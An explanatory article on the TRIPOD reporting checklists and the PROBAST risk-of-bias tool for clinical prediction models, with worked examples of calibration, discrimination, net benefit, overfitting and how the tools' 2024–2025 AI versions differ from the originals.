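# TRIPOD and PROBAST: reporting and appraising clinical prediction models, and how both tools treat dataset shift

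## Clinical prediction models and the two tools

A clinical prediction model uses several facts about a patient to estimate a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient has a condition now, such as a malignant tumour. A prognostic model estimates the probability of a later event, such as a heart attack within ten years. Doctors and patients use these estimates when deciding on further tests, referral, monitoring, treatment or lifestyle changes.

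Two documents set the standards for research on such models. TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis) is a checklist of what a published study of a model must report. PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool) is a structured set of questions for judging whether a study is biased and whether its model fits an intended use. Both were written when most models were regression equations, but their current versions also cover machine learning.

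### Two models in use

ADNEX is a diagnostic model for women with an ovarian tumour who are due for surgery. It uses clinical information and ultrasound measurements to estimate the probability that the tumour is malignant. Surgeons at a cancer centre can use this probability to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, and doctors elsewhere can use it to decide whom to refer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives 10% as a common threshold for advanced surgery. According to *ADNEX-AI* (2025), guidelines endorse the model and many centres use it to sort their patients.

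American doctors now use a prognostic model, the PREVENT-ASCVD equations, to decide whom to offer cholesterol-lowering drugs. The equations estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke for adults aged 30 to 79 who have no known disease of the arteries. The 2026 American guideline on blood lipids, summarized in Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, recommends drug treatment at a risk of 5% or more and considers it reasonable, after a discussion with the patient, from 3% up to 5%. A patient whose true risk is 6% but whose estimate is 4% therefore gets weaker advice than the guideline intends. In England, the national guideline, NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), recommends QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84. NICE also warns that such tools may underestimate risk in some groups, including people with severe mental illness and people on treatment for HIV.

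### A small model to calculate with

Real models have too many terms to work by hand. An invented one with two predictors is enough to show the mechanics:

> log-odds = −5.0 + 0.05 × age + 1.0 × (prior admission)

Let the outcome be an emergency hospital admission within the next year. Age is in years, and "prior admission" is 1 for a patient who was in hospital during the past year and 0 for anyone else. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. To get back from log-odds to a probability takes the logistic formula, which Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give for models of this type:

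> p = exp(log-odds) / (1 + exp(log-odds))

For a 70-year-old with a prior admission, the sum is −5.0 + 3.5 + 1.0 = −0.5, and the formula gives a probability of 38%. Without the prior admission, the sum is −1.5 and the probability is 18%. A prior admission multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at every age, but how much it changes the probability depends on the patient's risk without one. For a 30-year-old, it raises the probability only from 3% to 8%.

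A random forest or a neural network replaces the weighted sum with a far more complex calculation, often one that can't be printed as an equation. It still takes predictors (called "features" in machine learning) as input and produces a probability.

### Building a model and testing it

Development, or training, means choosing the predictors and estimating the numbers, here −5.0, 0.05 and 1.0. Because the numbers are estimated from a finite set of patients, they partly reflect chance. If the older patients in the data happened to include a few unusually sick ones, the weight on age will be too large. A model that fits many such chance patterns is overfitted, which means it does well on the patients it was developed on and worse on new ones.

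*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much testing a model on the patients used to fit it can inflate its score. The team used data on 20,207 trauma patients from the CRASH-2 trial, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days, and fitted models with fourteen predictors. Four of these were real (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten were pure noise. They repeated the fitting on 500 resampled subsets, with sizes from 200 to 10,000 patients, and tested each model on the same patients used to fit it. They measured performance with the c-statistic, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model fitted to all the data scored 0.815. In the small subsets the scores ran from 0.7 to just under 1, and most were well above 0.815. The noise predictors could not help predict deaths in new patients, but in a small sample some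 of them matched the deaths by chance, which raised the score.

A score of that kind is the model's apparent performance, meaning its performance in the data used to build it. Internal validation tries to correct the overestimate, or optimism, in this score without collecting new patients. In bootstrapping, researchers draw many samples with replacement from the development data, rebuild the model in each one, and measure how much worse each rebuilt model performs on the original data than on its own sample. The average difference estimates the optimism. A more popular method is to split the patients at random into one set for building the model and one for testing it. Collins and colleagues advise against this in most cases because it leaves fewer patients for building the model and often too few for testing it.

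External validation tests a model on patients whose data were not used to develop it. Researchers apply the model as its developers specified it, without refitting, and compare its predictions with the patients' outcomes. The new patients may come from a later period at the same hospitals, from another country, or from a different setting, as when a model developed in hospital clinics is tested in general practice. Good results in patients much like the original ones show that the model's performance is reproducible, and good results in patients chosen to be different show that it also performs well in other populations or settings.

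Older papers call all of this testing "validation", and many call a model "validated" once somebody has tested it. The word suggests that the model works well, even when the study found that it predicted badly. Performance also varies between places and periods, so a good result in one hospital does not show that the model will work well in the next. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." They use the term "evaluation" instead.

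### Discrimination, calibration and net benefit

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Pair every patient who has the outcome with every patient who does not, and count the pairs in which the first has the higher predicted probability:

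> c = (correctly ordered pairs) / (all such pairs)

Van Calster and colleagues calculate the c-statistic and 31 other measures for ADNEX in 894 women who took no part in its development. The tumour was malignant in 434 women and benign in 460, which makes 199,640 pairs. The c-statistic was 0.91. It depends only on the ranking of the predicted probabilities, not their size. Dividing every ADNEX prediction by 100 would leave the c-statistic at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

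Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients with a predicted probability of 20% should have the outcome. The simplest check compares the total number of outcomes predicted with the total observed.

> O:E = (number of patients with the outcome) / (sum of the predicted probabilities)

The ideal is 1. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, so the predictions added up to about 353 cancers where there were 434.

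The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. The analyst fits a new logistic model to the outcomes, with the old model's log-odds as its only input, and holds the weight on that input at 1:

> log-odds of the outcome = a + (predicted log-odds)

The intercept a should be 0, and a positive value means that predictions are too low on average. ADNEX's intercept was 0.81. If the small admission model had the same error, the 70-year-old without a prior admission would have an actual risk of 33%, not the predicted 18%.

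For the calibration slope the analyst lets the weight vary as well:

> log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (predicted log-odds)

Here b should be 1. A value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. This is the usual sign of overfitting. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1. Its predictions were therefore too low overall but had about the right spread.

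A calibration plot shows calibration across the whole range of predictions. It plots observed frequency against predicted probability, with a smoothed curve through the data, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Riley and colleagues give an example where the plot is indispensable. They took a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 2,188 patients, and applied it to 38,642 others from the same trial. The O:E ratio was nearly perfect at 1.01, but the slope was 0.72. The plot showed that predictions up to about 15% matched the observed deaths, while those above 20% were too high. Most patients had low predictions, so the total numbers of predicted and observed deaths were still close. Whether the miscalibration matters depends on the decision the model is used for. Riley and colleagues think the model might still be useful, because doctors would change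 their decisions at risks of around 5% to 10%, where its calibration was very good.

Net benefit measures whether a model is worth acting on, which discrimination and calibration do not show. Calculating it requires a threshold t, the probability at or above which the doctor would intervene. Choosing t is a medical judgement that weighs the harm of treating someone needlessly against the harm of missing someone who needed treatment.

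> net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (patients at or above the threshold who have the outcome), FP is the number of false positives (patients at or above it who do not), and n is the number of patients. With t at 10%, the weight t/(1 − t) is 1/9, which means the surgeon accepts nine needless advanced operations for each needed one. ADNEX estimated a risk of at least 10% for 414 women with cancer and 164 without, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.44. Without the model, a doctor could give advanced surgery to nobody, for a net benefit of 0, or to everybody, for a net benefit of 0.43.

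The model's margin over surgery for everybody looks thin because nearly half of these women had cancer and the threshold is low, so operating on all of them is already a decent policy. Using the model means that 20 women with cancer get the lesser operation and 296 women with benign tumours are spared the greater one. At nine to one, those 296 count as much as 33 cancers. ADNEX did better than both simple policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians in several countries thought reasonable. A model can therefore be visibly miscalibrated and still improve decisions, but errors close to the threshold can also leave patients worse off than if the doctor had treated everyone alike.

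### TRIPOD and PROBAST

All of these calculations require a published model, but for years publications often left out necessary details. Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, described three reviews that found poor reporting. The reviews covered 47 reports of new cancer models from 2005, 39 reports of models for type 2 diabetes, and 71 reports that six leading general medical journals published in 2008. Papers left out which predictors the researchers had tried, how they had handled missing data, and how they had arrived at the final model. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* explains that clinicians can use a model only if they have everything they need to calculate a patient's risk. Collins and colleagues, in the 2024 statement, call anything short of good reporting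 "little more than avoidable research waste". Researchers have produced more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease, and one estimate puts the number of articles that develop a model at nearly 250,000. Doctors routinely use very few of these models.

TRIPOD was published in response in January 2015, as a 22-item checklist for studies that develop a prediction model, evaluate one, or do both. It covers what authors should report, not how they should build the model, so a complete checklist is no evidence that the work was done well. The 2015 version was written with regression in mind. TRIPOD+AI, published in April 2024, replaces it and applies to both regression and machine learning. Its developers also say that it is not a tool for appraising quality, and refer readers who want one to PROBAST.

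PROBAST followed TRIPOD in 2019 and is for people who read and use these studies. *PROBAST* describes a tool with four domains (participants, predictors, outcome and analysis), which a steering group settled after consulting 38 experts. In each domain, the assessor answers signalling questions, where a "no" flags a possible problem, and then rates the domain. Systematic reviewers were the obvious users, but *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, March 2025), which replaces the 2019 tool, is also meant for journal editors, regulators and hospitals considering buying a model. Its main change is that assessors judge how well a model was built separately from how far its performance figures can be trusted.

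That separation matters because a paper can describe a badly built model in perfect detail, and a careful study can measure a bad model's performance without bias. Five notions need keeping apart, and the small admission model shows the difference between them:

- Reporting is complete when the paper prints −5.0, 0.05 and 1.0, along with whatever else a reader needs to use the model and check the study.
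- Development quality is how soundly the researchers arrived at those three numbers.
- Risk of bias is the potential for systematic error in a study's estimate of how well the model predicts.
- Applicability is how well the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the use that an assessor has in mind.
- Dataset shift is a difference between the data behind the three numbers and the data the model meets in use.

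## Complete reporting: what TRIPOD requires

A report on a prediction model is complete when someone who wasn't involved in the study can judge how the researchers worked, test the model on other patients, and calculate a new patient's risk. Readers need a description of the methods to judge the study, exact definitions of the predictors and outcome to test the model, and the full model to test or use it.

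### A missing intercept

Omitting a single number can make a model useless. If a paper on the small admission model reports the weights for age (0.05) and prior admission (1.0) but omits the intercept (−5.0), readers can't calculate a patient's risk. A table of odds ratios, 1.05 per year of age and 2.7 for a prior admission, would have the same gap. For the 70-year-old with a prior admission, a reader can add 3.5 and 1.0 to get 4.5, but needs the intercept to get the log-odds. The patient's risk is 38% with the true intercept, but it would be 8% with an intercept of −7.0 and 82% with −3.0, and the reader can't tell which is right.

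The sums still put patients in the right order, so another team could calculate the c-statistic. It could also estimate the calibration slope, because adding the same constant to every patient's log-odds does not change the slope. But the team could not calculate net benefit or find out whether the predictions are too high or too low on average, and doctors could not use the model.

For outcomes that lie years ahead, researchers usually fit a Cox regression, where the baseline survival does the intercept's job. This is the proportion of patients still free of the outcome at a given time when every predictor is at its reference value:

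> risk = 1 − (baseline survival)^exp(weighted sum of the predictors)

A patient whose weighted sum is 0.7 has a ten-year risk of about 10% if the baseline survival at ten years is 95%, but 28% if it is 85%. The 2015 checklist therefore requires authors to report all the coefficients and the intercept or baseline survival.

### The two checklists

TRIPOD 2015 has 22 items, or 37 if their lettered parts are counted separately. Of these 37, 25 apply to every study, six only to studies that develop a model, and six only to studies that test one on new patients. TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items and 52 subitems. Forty of the subitems are marked D;E and apply to both development and evaluation studies, eight are marked D and apply only to development, and four are marked E and apply only to evaluation. A paper therefore has 48 subitems to report if it only develops a model and 44 if it only evaluates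 one.

The items run from title to discussion, but authors may report them in any order. They may put details in a supplement or refer to a public protocol. If something is unknown or irrelevant, they should say so. Collins and colleagues recommend that authors submit the filled-in checklist with their manuscript, giving the page or line where each item appears, so that editors and reviewers can check it.

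The main changes between the versions are these:

| Matter | TRIPOD 2015 | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | All regression coefficients, with the intercept or baseline survival | Formula, code, saved model or programming interface, with any restrictions on access |
| Study size | How the researchers arrived at it | The same, with a justification that it was sufficient |
| Performance results | Measures with confidence intervals | The same, including results for key subgroups |
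| Fairness | No item | One item of its own, and parts of eleven others |
| Protocol, data and code | One item on supplementary resources | Separate items for protocol, registration, data and code |
| Patient and public involvement | No item | One item |
| Abstract | One item listing what to summarize | A separate checklist of 13 items |

The new wording in the first row lists several ways to provide a model, so that the checklist is neutral between methods, including those such as random forests that have no coefficients to print. In the 2024 statement, Collins and colleagues also use "evaluation data" for the data used to test a finished model, because in machine learning "validation data" can mean either that or the data used to tune the model.

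Fairness here means that a model does not discriminate against people by attributes such as age, sex, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. Authors describe known health inequalities between groups (item 3c), state whether they prepared the data and assessed the outcome in the same way for each group (items 7 and 8a), and report performance in key subgroups (item 23a). They also give their reasons for choosing the outcome, a choice that can itself make a model unfair. If poorer patients are admitted to hospital less often than equally ill richer patients, a model that predicts admission will give the poorer patients lower risks, and a doctor who reads those risks as a measure of illness will underestimate their need. Collins and colleagues point out that including enough people from a disadvantaged group in the data does not guarantee a fair model.

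The abstract has its own checklist because many readers read only the abstract. Among other things, authors must report the numbers of participants and outcome events, the predictors in the final model, and the model's performance with confidence intervals. TRIPOD 2015 also required authors to report the separate association between each candidate predictor and the outcome if they had calculated it, but TRIPOD+AI does not.

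### Who chose the items

Both checklists are based on expert consensus. For the first, Collins and colleagues collected 129 possible items from the literature and merged them into 76. They then surveyed a small group of specialists and finalized the list after 24 people met for three days in Oxford in June 2011.

The second involved many more people. The steering group began with 65 candidate items, drawn from TRIPOD 2015, other checklists, and reviews of machine learning studies. It put them through a Delphi survey, in which experts rate items anonymously, see how the whole group rated them, and rate again. In the first round, in spring 2021, 170 of the 292 people invited took part. An item went forward if at least 70% of them thought it desirable or essential, and the steering group dropped, merged or reworded the others. In the second round, the following winter, 200 of 395 people rated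 59 items. Patient and public involvement fell just short, at 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion. In July 2022, 28 people met online to discuss and vote on that item and 16 others that were new or reworded.

This procedure shows what a large group of specialists believes readers need, but not whether those details help readers judge or use models better. The group was also mostly Western, with 123 of the 200 people in the second round from Europe, 56 from North America and one from Africa. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026), a review that applied both checklists to published models, concludes that reporting guidelines should move beyond expert opinion and build on structured methodological frameworks.

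### The items that carry most weight

TRIPOD requires authors to define the outcome and its time horizon, and to explain how and when they assessed it (8a), because anyone who tests or uses the model has to reproduce its definitions. "Emergency admission within a year" doesn't specify whether a night in the emergency department counts, or how to classify a patient who dies at home without being admitted. A team that decides these cases differently will count a different number of outcomes, and may blame the model for the difference.

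Papers must define predictors just as precisely (9b). If the developers counted only emergency stays as a prior admission, but a hospital's software also counts planned surgery, the software will wrongly add 1.0 to some patients' log-odds. A 70-year-old who had a planned hip replacement would get a risk of 38% instead of 18%.

When an outcome or predictor depends on judgement, such as the reading of a scan, authors describe the qualifications and demographic characteristics of the people who made the judgement (8b and 9c) and report whether they were blinded (8c and 9b). A radiologist who knows that a tumour was malignant may see more warning signs in the scan, which makes the scan look like a better predictor than it will be in practice.

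Authors also report how they chose their initial predictors and whether they discarded any before building the model (9a), because this affects the risk of overfitting. If researchers tried forty predictors and kept the best four, those four are more likely to have looked good by chance than if the researchers had tried only four. For the same reason, authors explain and justify the study size (10) and give the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis (21). A study of 10,000 patients in which only 50 had the outcome provides little information for estimating the weights.

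How researchers handle missing data (11) can change the model itself. If a fifth of the patients in the admission study have no hospital records for the past year, the researchers could drop these patients, count them as having had no prior admission, or impute the missing values, which means filling in plausible ones based on the rest of the data. Each choice can lead to different weights. A reader who does not know which choice the researchers made cannot judge the result or treat new patients' missing records in the same way.

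The next group of items covers how the researchers turned data into a model. They report whether they split the data and for what purpose (12a), and how they entered each predictor into the calculation (12b). The second of these can decide whether anyone else can run the model. Many analysts standardize a predictor by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. With an average age of 60 and a standard deviation of 15 years, the admission model becomes:

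> log-odds = −2.0 + 0.75 × (standardized age) + 1.0 × (prior admission)

It gives every patient the same risk as before. But if a paper reports −2.0, 0.75 and 1.0 without the 60 and the 15, readers can't calculate a patient's risk, just as they couldn't if the intercept were missing.

Authors then name the type of model, explain why they chose it, and describe every step of building it, including the method of internal validation (12c). In machine learning, these steps include tuning the hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns from data, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Readers need a description of the tuning to tell whether the researchers tried hundreds of settings and kept the one that scored best on the test patients. Doing so in effect uses those patients to build the model and makes the score too optimistic.

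Authors specify every measure and plot they used to evaluate performance and explain why they chose them (12e). The item names discrimination, calibration and clinical utility only as examples. Authors also state whether the model produces a probability or a classification, and justify any threshold (15). Readers cannot check calibration if a paper reports only "high risk" and "low risk".

When an outcome is rare, some researchers rebalance the data before fitting the model, for example by discarding most of the patients who did not have the outcome. Under item 13 (class imbalance), they must explain why and how they did this, and what they did to recalibrate the predictions. Suppose the developers of the admission model kept every patient who was admitted but only one in five of the others. The odds of admission in the remaining data would be five times too high. A model fitted to these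 data would have much the same weights, but its intercept would be higher by the logarithm of 5, about 1.6. The 70-year-old without a prior admission would get a risk of 53% instead of 18%. The ranking of patients would hardly change, so the error would not show in the c-statistic. Subtracting 1.6 from the intercept would correct it.

Several items require only disclosure. Authors describe "any approaches" they used to address fairness (14), so a team that used none has nothing to describe. Under the open science items (18), authors say where to find the protocol or state that they did not prepare one, and they report whether and how the data and analysis code are available. A paper can therefore be fully reported without sharing anything except the model.

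Item 22 requires authors to provide the model in a form that allows predictions for new patients and lets third parties evaluate and implement it. Authors who evaluate someone else's model must explain how they calculated its predictions (item 12g), since a transcription error or a different software version could make a good model appear to perform poorly.

Two items cover clinical use and apply only to development studies. Authors must report what to do when a predictor is missing or of poor quality (27a), and whether users have to handle the inputs themselves and how much expertise that takes (27b). ADNEX, for example, uses ultrasound measurements, so a doctor considering it needs to know how skilled the person doing the scan must be. With the admission model, a patient who has just moved from another region may have hospital records that have not yet arrived. If those records include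 an admission, software that treats an empty field as "no" will underestimate the patient's risk.

Other items cover the source and dates of the data, the setting, treatments, differences between the development and evaluation data, variation between hospitals, and model updating.

### Models without an equation

A deep neural network may have millions of weights, too many to print in a journal, but it can still satisfy item 22 if its developers release a file that others can run. Complete reporting in this sense does not make a model understandable, because outsiders can enter patients' data, obtain probabilities and compare them with the outcomes without knowing how the network arrived at them.

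Releasing code is often not enough to let others test a model. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, distinguish the analysis code, which covers data cleaning, model building and evaluation (item 18f), from what is needed to run the finished model (item 22). For a neural network, the trained weights may be in separate files. With only the analysis code, another team could train a similar network if it had the data, but it could not test the one in the paper. Shared code also often lacks basic information, such as its software dependencies, licence terms and preservation plans. TRIPOD-Code is meant to be a checklist for reporting this information. When the protocol appeared in February 2026, a review of code from published studies was already under way. The team plans to invite at least 200 people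 to a Delphi survey before writing the checklist.

Proprietary models are harder to classify. A company may sell a risk score to hospitals and keep the formula secret. Under the 2015 wording, a paper developing such a score was plainly incomplete because it left out the coefficients. TRIPOD+AI accepts a programming interface that lets outsiders submit patients' data and receive predictions, and it asks authors to declare restrictions such as "proprietary". Other researchers can test the model through the interface, but they can't inspect it, and they depend on the company to keep the same version running. A paper that only declares its model proprietary discloses the restriction, but the report is still incomplete by the definition used here, because outsiders can't test or run the model. The checklist marks item 22 as applying only to development, so a hospital that independently evaluates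 the company's score can report its study completely without seeing the formula.

Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models when they developed TRIPOD+AI. A researcher can give one of these models a patient's notes and ask for the probability of death in hospital, but the answer may depend on the wording of the request, the settings that control how random the output is, and which version the company is running at the time. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers such studies with 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of the subitems, 32 apply to every study. The others depend on the study's design and the model's task, which may be prediction, summarizing notes or answering patients' questions.

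TRIPOD-LLM requires authors to report the model's name, version and last date of training (6a), how they designed and selected their prompts (9a), and, for a closed model, the date they obtained its answers (7c). They must also give the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and in evaluation (5c). These dates help readers judge whether the test material was in the model's training data. If it was, the model's score is closer to apparent performance than to performance in new patients.

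For many commercial models, outsiders do not know what text the company used for training. Gallifant and colleagues allow researchers who study an existing model to cite what its developers have published or state that the information is unavailable. A study of a closed model can therefore satisfy the items on training data without describing those data. The guideline was also developed with less consultation than TRIPOD+AI. Gallifant and colleagues ran an expedited Delphi survey, which 26 of 56 invited people completed, and they acknowledge that this may limit the breadth of the consensus. To compensate, they treat the checklist as a living document, with an expert panel due to meet every three months to consider revisions.

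Other extensions cover different kinds of documents and data. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Snell, Levis and colleagues, 2023) provides TRIPOD-SRMA, a 26-item checklist for systematic reviews of prediction models. Snell and colleagues adapted it largely from PRISMA 2020, the general guideline for systematic reviews, which focuses on the effects of treatments. Reviewers of prediction models have to assess each development and each validation separately, and to report how they dealt with performance figures that the original papers omitted. They may have to request those figures from the papers' authors or reconstruct them from other results. *The TRIPOD-P reporting guideline for improving the integrity and transparency* (Dhiman, Whittle and Van Calster, 2023) announced a guideline for study protocols, which was still in preparation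 when the 2024 statement appeared. TRIPOD-Cluster covers data from several hospitals or other groups. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) adds a scoring system for how completely a paper follows the TRIPOD+AI checklist.

### Why a complete report can describe a bad study

Suppose a team with data on 200 patients tries forty predictors, drops every patient with a missing value, tests the model only on the patients used to build it, and reports a c-statistic of 0.95. If the paper describes all this and presents the model, its reporting can still be complete under TRIPOD. For the checklist items on internal validation and performance measures, the team would write that it did no internal validation and assessed only discrimination.

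Collins and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that TRIPOD+AI "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". But reporting and quality are not fully separate. In 2015, Collins and colleagues acknowledged an "implicit expectation" that authors have an appropriate design and have carried out certain analyses, since authors can't report an analysis they didn't do. The new item on sample size goes further by requiring authors to justify that the study was large enough. The team with 200 patients and forty predictors could hardly do that honestly, but it could still report completely by admitting that it has no justification.

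A worthless model can still be published in a journal that requires the checklist, and the completed form may look like a certificate of quality. But full reporting makes the model's flaws easier to find. If a study is badly reported, readers may see a c-statistic of 0.95 and have no reason to distrust it, whereas a full report of the same study would let anyone who knows the subject see within minutes that the figure is inflated. Collins and colleagues similarly warn that poor reporting can mask flaws that would harm patients if a hospital adopted the model.

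A reporting checklist that doesn't prescribe methods is also easier to agree on and stays current for longer. Experts can agree that authors should explain their sample size without agreeing on how to calculate it. The calculations also change, and the 2024 statement lists new guidance on sample size, for both development and evaluation, among the advances since 2015. If the checklist had prescribed the older methods, it would have been out of date by then.

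The reply only partly answers the objection, because it depends on readers having the skill to spot the flaws. Collins and colleagues also hope the checklist will benefit patients, policymakers and health professionals, many of whom could not say what is wrong with using forty predictors and 200 patients. For them, a completed checklist shows that the details are there for someone else to judge. The 2024 statement lists better research as a potential benefit of adherence, and researchers who know they will have to justify their sample size may plausibly think about it before they start, although the checklist cannot ensure that they do.

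## Risk of bias and development quality: what PROBAST asks

A complete report gives readers the information they need to judge a study, and PROBAST helps them judge it. Its central concept is the risk of bias, or systematic error, which can go in either direction. Apparent performance is usually too high, as the trauma models showed, but poor outcome records can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose the small admission model is perfectly calibrated, but a hospital's files miss one emergency admission in five. The O:E ratio will be 0.8, and the hospital will wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk.

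### What risk of bias is not

Testing a model on too few patients makes the estimate of its performance imprecise. Adding patients reduces this imprecision but does not remove bias. Shahzad, Khan and colleagues (2026) review 48 studies of models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth in *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*. When a paper gives no confidence interval, they estimate one with a standard approximation. With this method, a c-statistic of 0.75 has a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.85 if 20 of 400 patients had the outcome, and of 0.71 to 0.79 if 200 of 4,000 did.

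Weak performance is not evidence of bias either, since a c-statistic of 0.60 may accurately reflect a model that ranks patients poorly.

Poor reporting is a separate problem because it leaves the assessor unable to tell whether there is bias. PROBAST includes the answer "no information" for this, which assessors should use only when a paper gives too little detail for a judgement. It usually leads to a rating of "unclear", though the study itself may have been sound.

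PROBAST does not entirely separate bias from imprecision. Moons and colleagues warn against confusing the two, but one of their risk-of-bias questions is whether the sample used to test the model was large enough. An assessor who answers "no" may therefore rate an estimate as at high risk of bias when it is only imprecise.

### Why PROBAST+AI separates development from evaluation

The 2019 tool has 20 signalling questions: two on participants, three on predictors, six on the outcome and nine on the analysis. Assessors answer all of them for studies that build a model, and skip the few that apply only to building when a study only tests one. The definition of bias in *PROBAST* covers both kinds of study, because it includes shortcomings that distort the estimate of performance and those that lead "to an inadequate model to address the research question". A high-risk rating could therefore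 mean that the model was inadequate, that the estimate of its performance was wrong, or both.

PROBAST+AI has two parts, with 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation. The parts share 11 questions: three on participants and data sources, four on predictors and four on the outcome. The remaining questions cover analysis and differ between the parts, with five for development and seven for evaluation. Assessors rate concern about quality for development and risk of bias for evaluation.

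Moons and colleagues explain the choice of words by comparing a model to a drug or medical device, which a company manufactures once but others can test many times. A test estimates the model's true performance, and that estimate can be systematically wrong, so "risk of bias" fits. Developing a model, like manufacturing a drug, doesn't estimate a true value, so "quality" is a better word for how well it was done.

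Because development quality and risk of bias are judged separately, concern can be high for one and low for the other. If another team tests the earlier model, built from 200 patients and forty predictors, on 20,000 new patients with complete records and finds a c-statistic of 0.62, concern about development quality is high. But the risk of bias in this evaluation is low, so readers can be confident that the model is poor.

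In the opposite case, a good model performs poorly because the test is flawed. Suppose researchers built the admission model carefully from 100,000 patients, but a hospital without records of prior admissions tests it by leaving that predictor out. This treats every patient as having had no prior admission, so the predictions are too low for those who did have one.

The rating labels are easy to misread. "Low concern" about quality means high quality, and "high concern" means low quality.

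Moons and colleagues prepared the update by surveying more than 50 researchers who had used the 2019 tool on COVID-19 models. They then ran three Delphi rounds, in which a question normally needed agreement from at least 80% of respondents, and held a meeting of 26 people in October 2023. As with TRIPOD, the result is based mainly on expert judgement. *PROBAST* acknowledged in 2019 that there was "limited empirical evidence" about which sources of bias matter most.

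Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who did not help develop the tool, compare PROBAST+AI with the original PROBAST in a Chinese guide, *PROBAST+AI: an interpretation of the tool*. PROBAST+AI drops two questions that fit only regression, including whether the weights in the final model match the reported analysis. It adds questions about preparing the predictors, class imbalance, data leakage, and how researchers test a model within their own data.

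### From answers to ratings

An assessment has four steps. In the first, assessors state the model's intended use, including the patients, outcome, time horizon, setting and any model to compare it with. In the second, they classify the study as development, evaluation or both. Adding a predictor to an existing model counts as development. A paper that only tests an existing model needs just the evaluation part, but most papers that only develop a model need both parts because they also report how well it performed in their own data. Each model in a paper needs its own assessment.

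The third step is to answer the signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", or in some cases "not applicable". The developers worded every question so that "yes" points to a low risk of bias. The assessor uses the answers to rate the risk of bias in each domain as low, high or unclear. The assessor also rates applicability for every domain except analysis, but this rating has no signalling questions.

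In both versions of PROBAST, the assessor decides whether a single "no" makes a domain high risk, and should record the reasons. Many users prefer a stricter rule. Zou and colleagues say that one "no" or "probably no" normally makes the whole domain high risk. A review from June 2026, *Machine learning-based prediction models for severe Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia in Chinese children*, rated a domain low risk only if every answer was favourable. A strict rule is easier to apply consistently, but it gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a serious one.

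In the fourth step, the assessor combines the domain ratings into an overall rating. The overall rating is high if any domain is rated high, low if all are low, and unclear if some are unclear and the rest are low.

Under the 2019 rules, assessors should normally downgrade a study without external validation to high risk, even if all four domains are low, unless the researchers used a very large dataset and some form of internal validation. Moons and colleagues describe the same exception differently. An assessor may rate the analysis domain high because the study lacks external validation, but can still change the overall rating to low if the dataset was large, the researchers validated the model internally, and the other three domains are low.

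Neither paper specifies how large the dataset must be. The reasoning is that overfitting almost disappears when the data are plentiful relative to the model's complexity, so performance measured on patients from the same hospital should be close to the model's true performance there. Dataset shift can make that estimate inaccurate for another hospital.

### How the analysis goes wrong

Shahzad and colleagues applied PROBAST+AI to their 48 studies and rated 40 at high risk of bias, seven at unclear risk and one at low risk. The analysis domain contributed to 37 of the 40 high ratings. Its questions are the most technical in the tool, and each addresses a specific way that bias can arise.

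**Too few events.** Overfitting grows with the number of predictors and shrinks with the number of events, meaning patients who had the outcome. For predictors that are pure noise, the size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose there are k of them, independent and normally distributed, and that n₁ patients had the outcome and n₀ did not. A regression model fitted to these patients will have an apparent c-statistic of roughly:

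> c ≈ Φ(√(k × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) / 2))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 60 noise predictors, 150 events and 2,850 other patients, c is 0.68, although the model has no predictive ability and so its true c-statistic is 0.5. The value of c would be 0.56 with ten times as many patients in each group and 0.52 with a hundred times as many.

An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per predictor. Statisticians have proposed other figures, from below ten to as high as fifty, and Zou and colleagues advise caution with all of them. The number needed also depends on how strongly the predictors relate to the outcome and how complex the model is, which is hard to establish for many machine learning methods. Researchers can limit overfitting with penalization, which pulls the weights towards zero, but Zou and colleagues note that this may not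 be enough when the sample is very small.

Shahzad and colleagues cite a minimum of 100 events, and preferably 200, for testing a model on new patients. Several of the test sets in their review had fewer than 60 patients in total.

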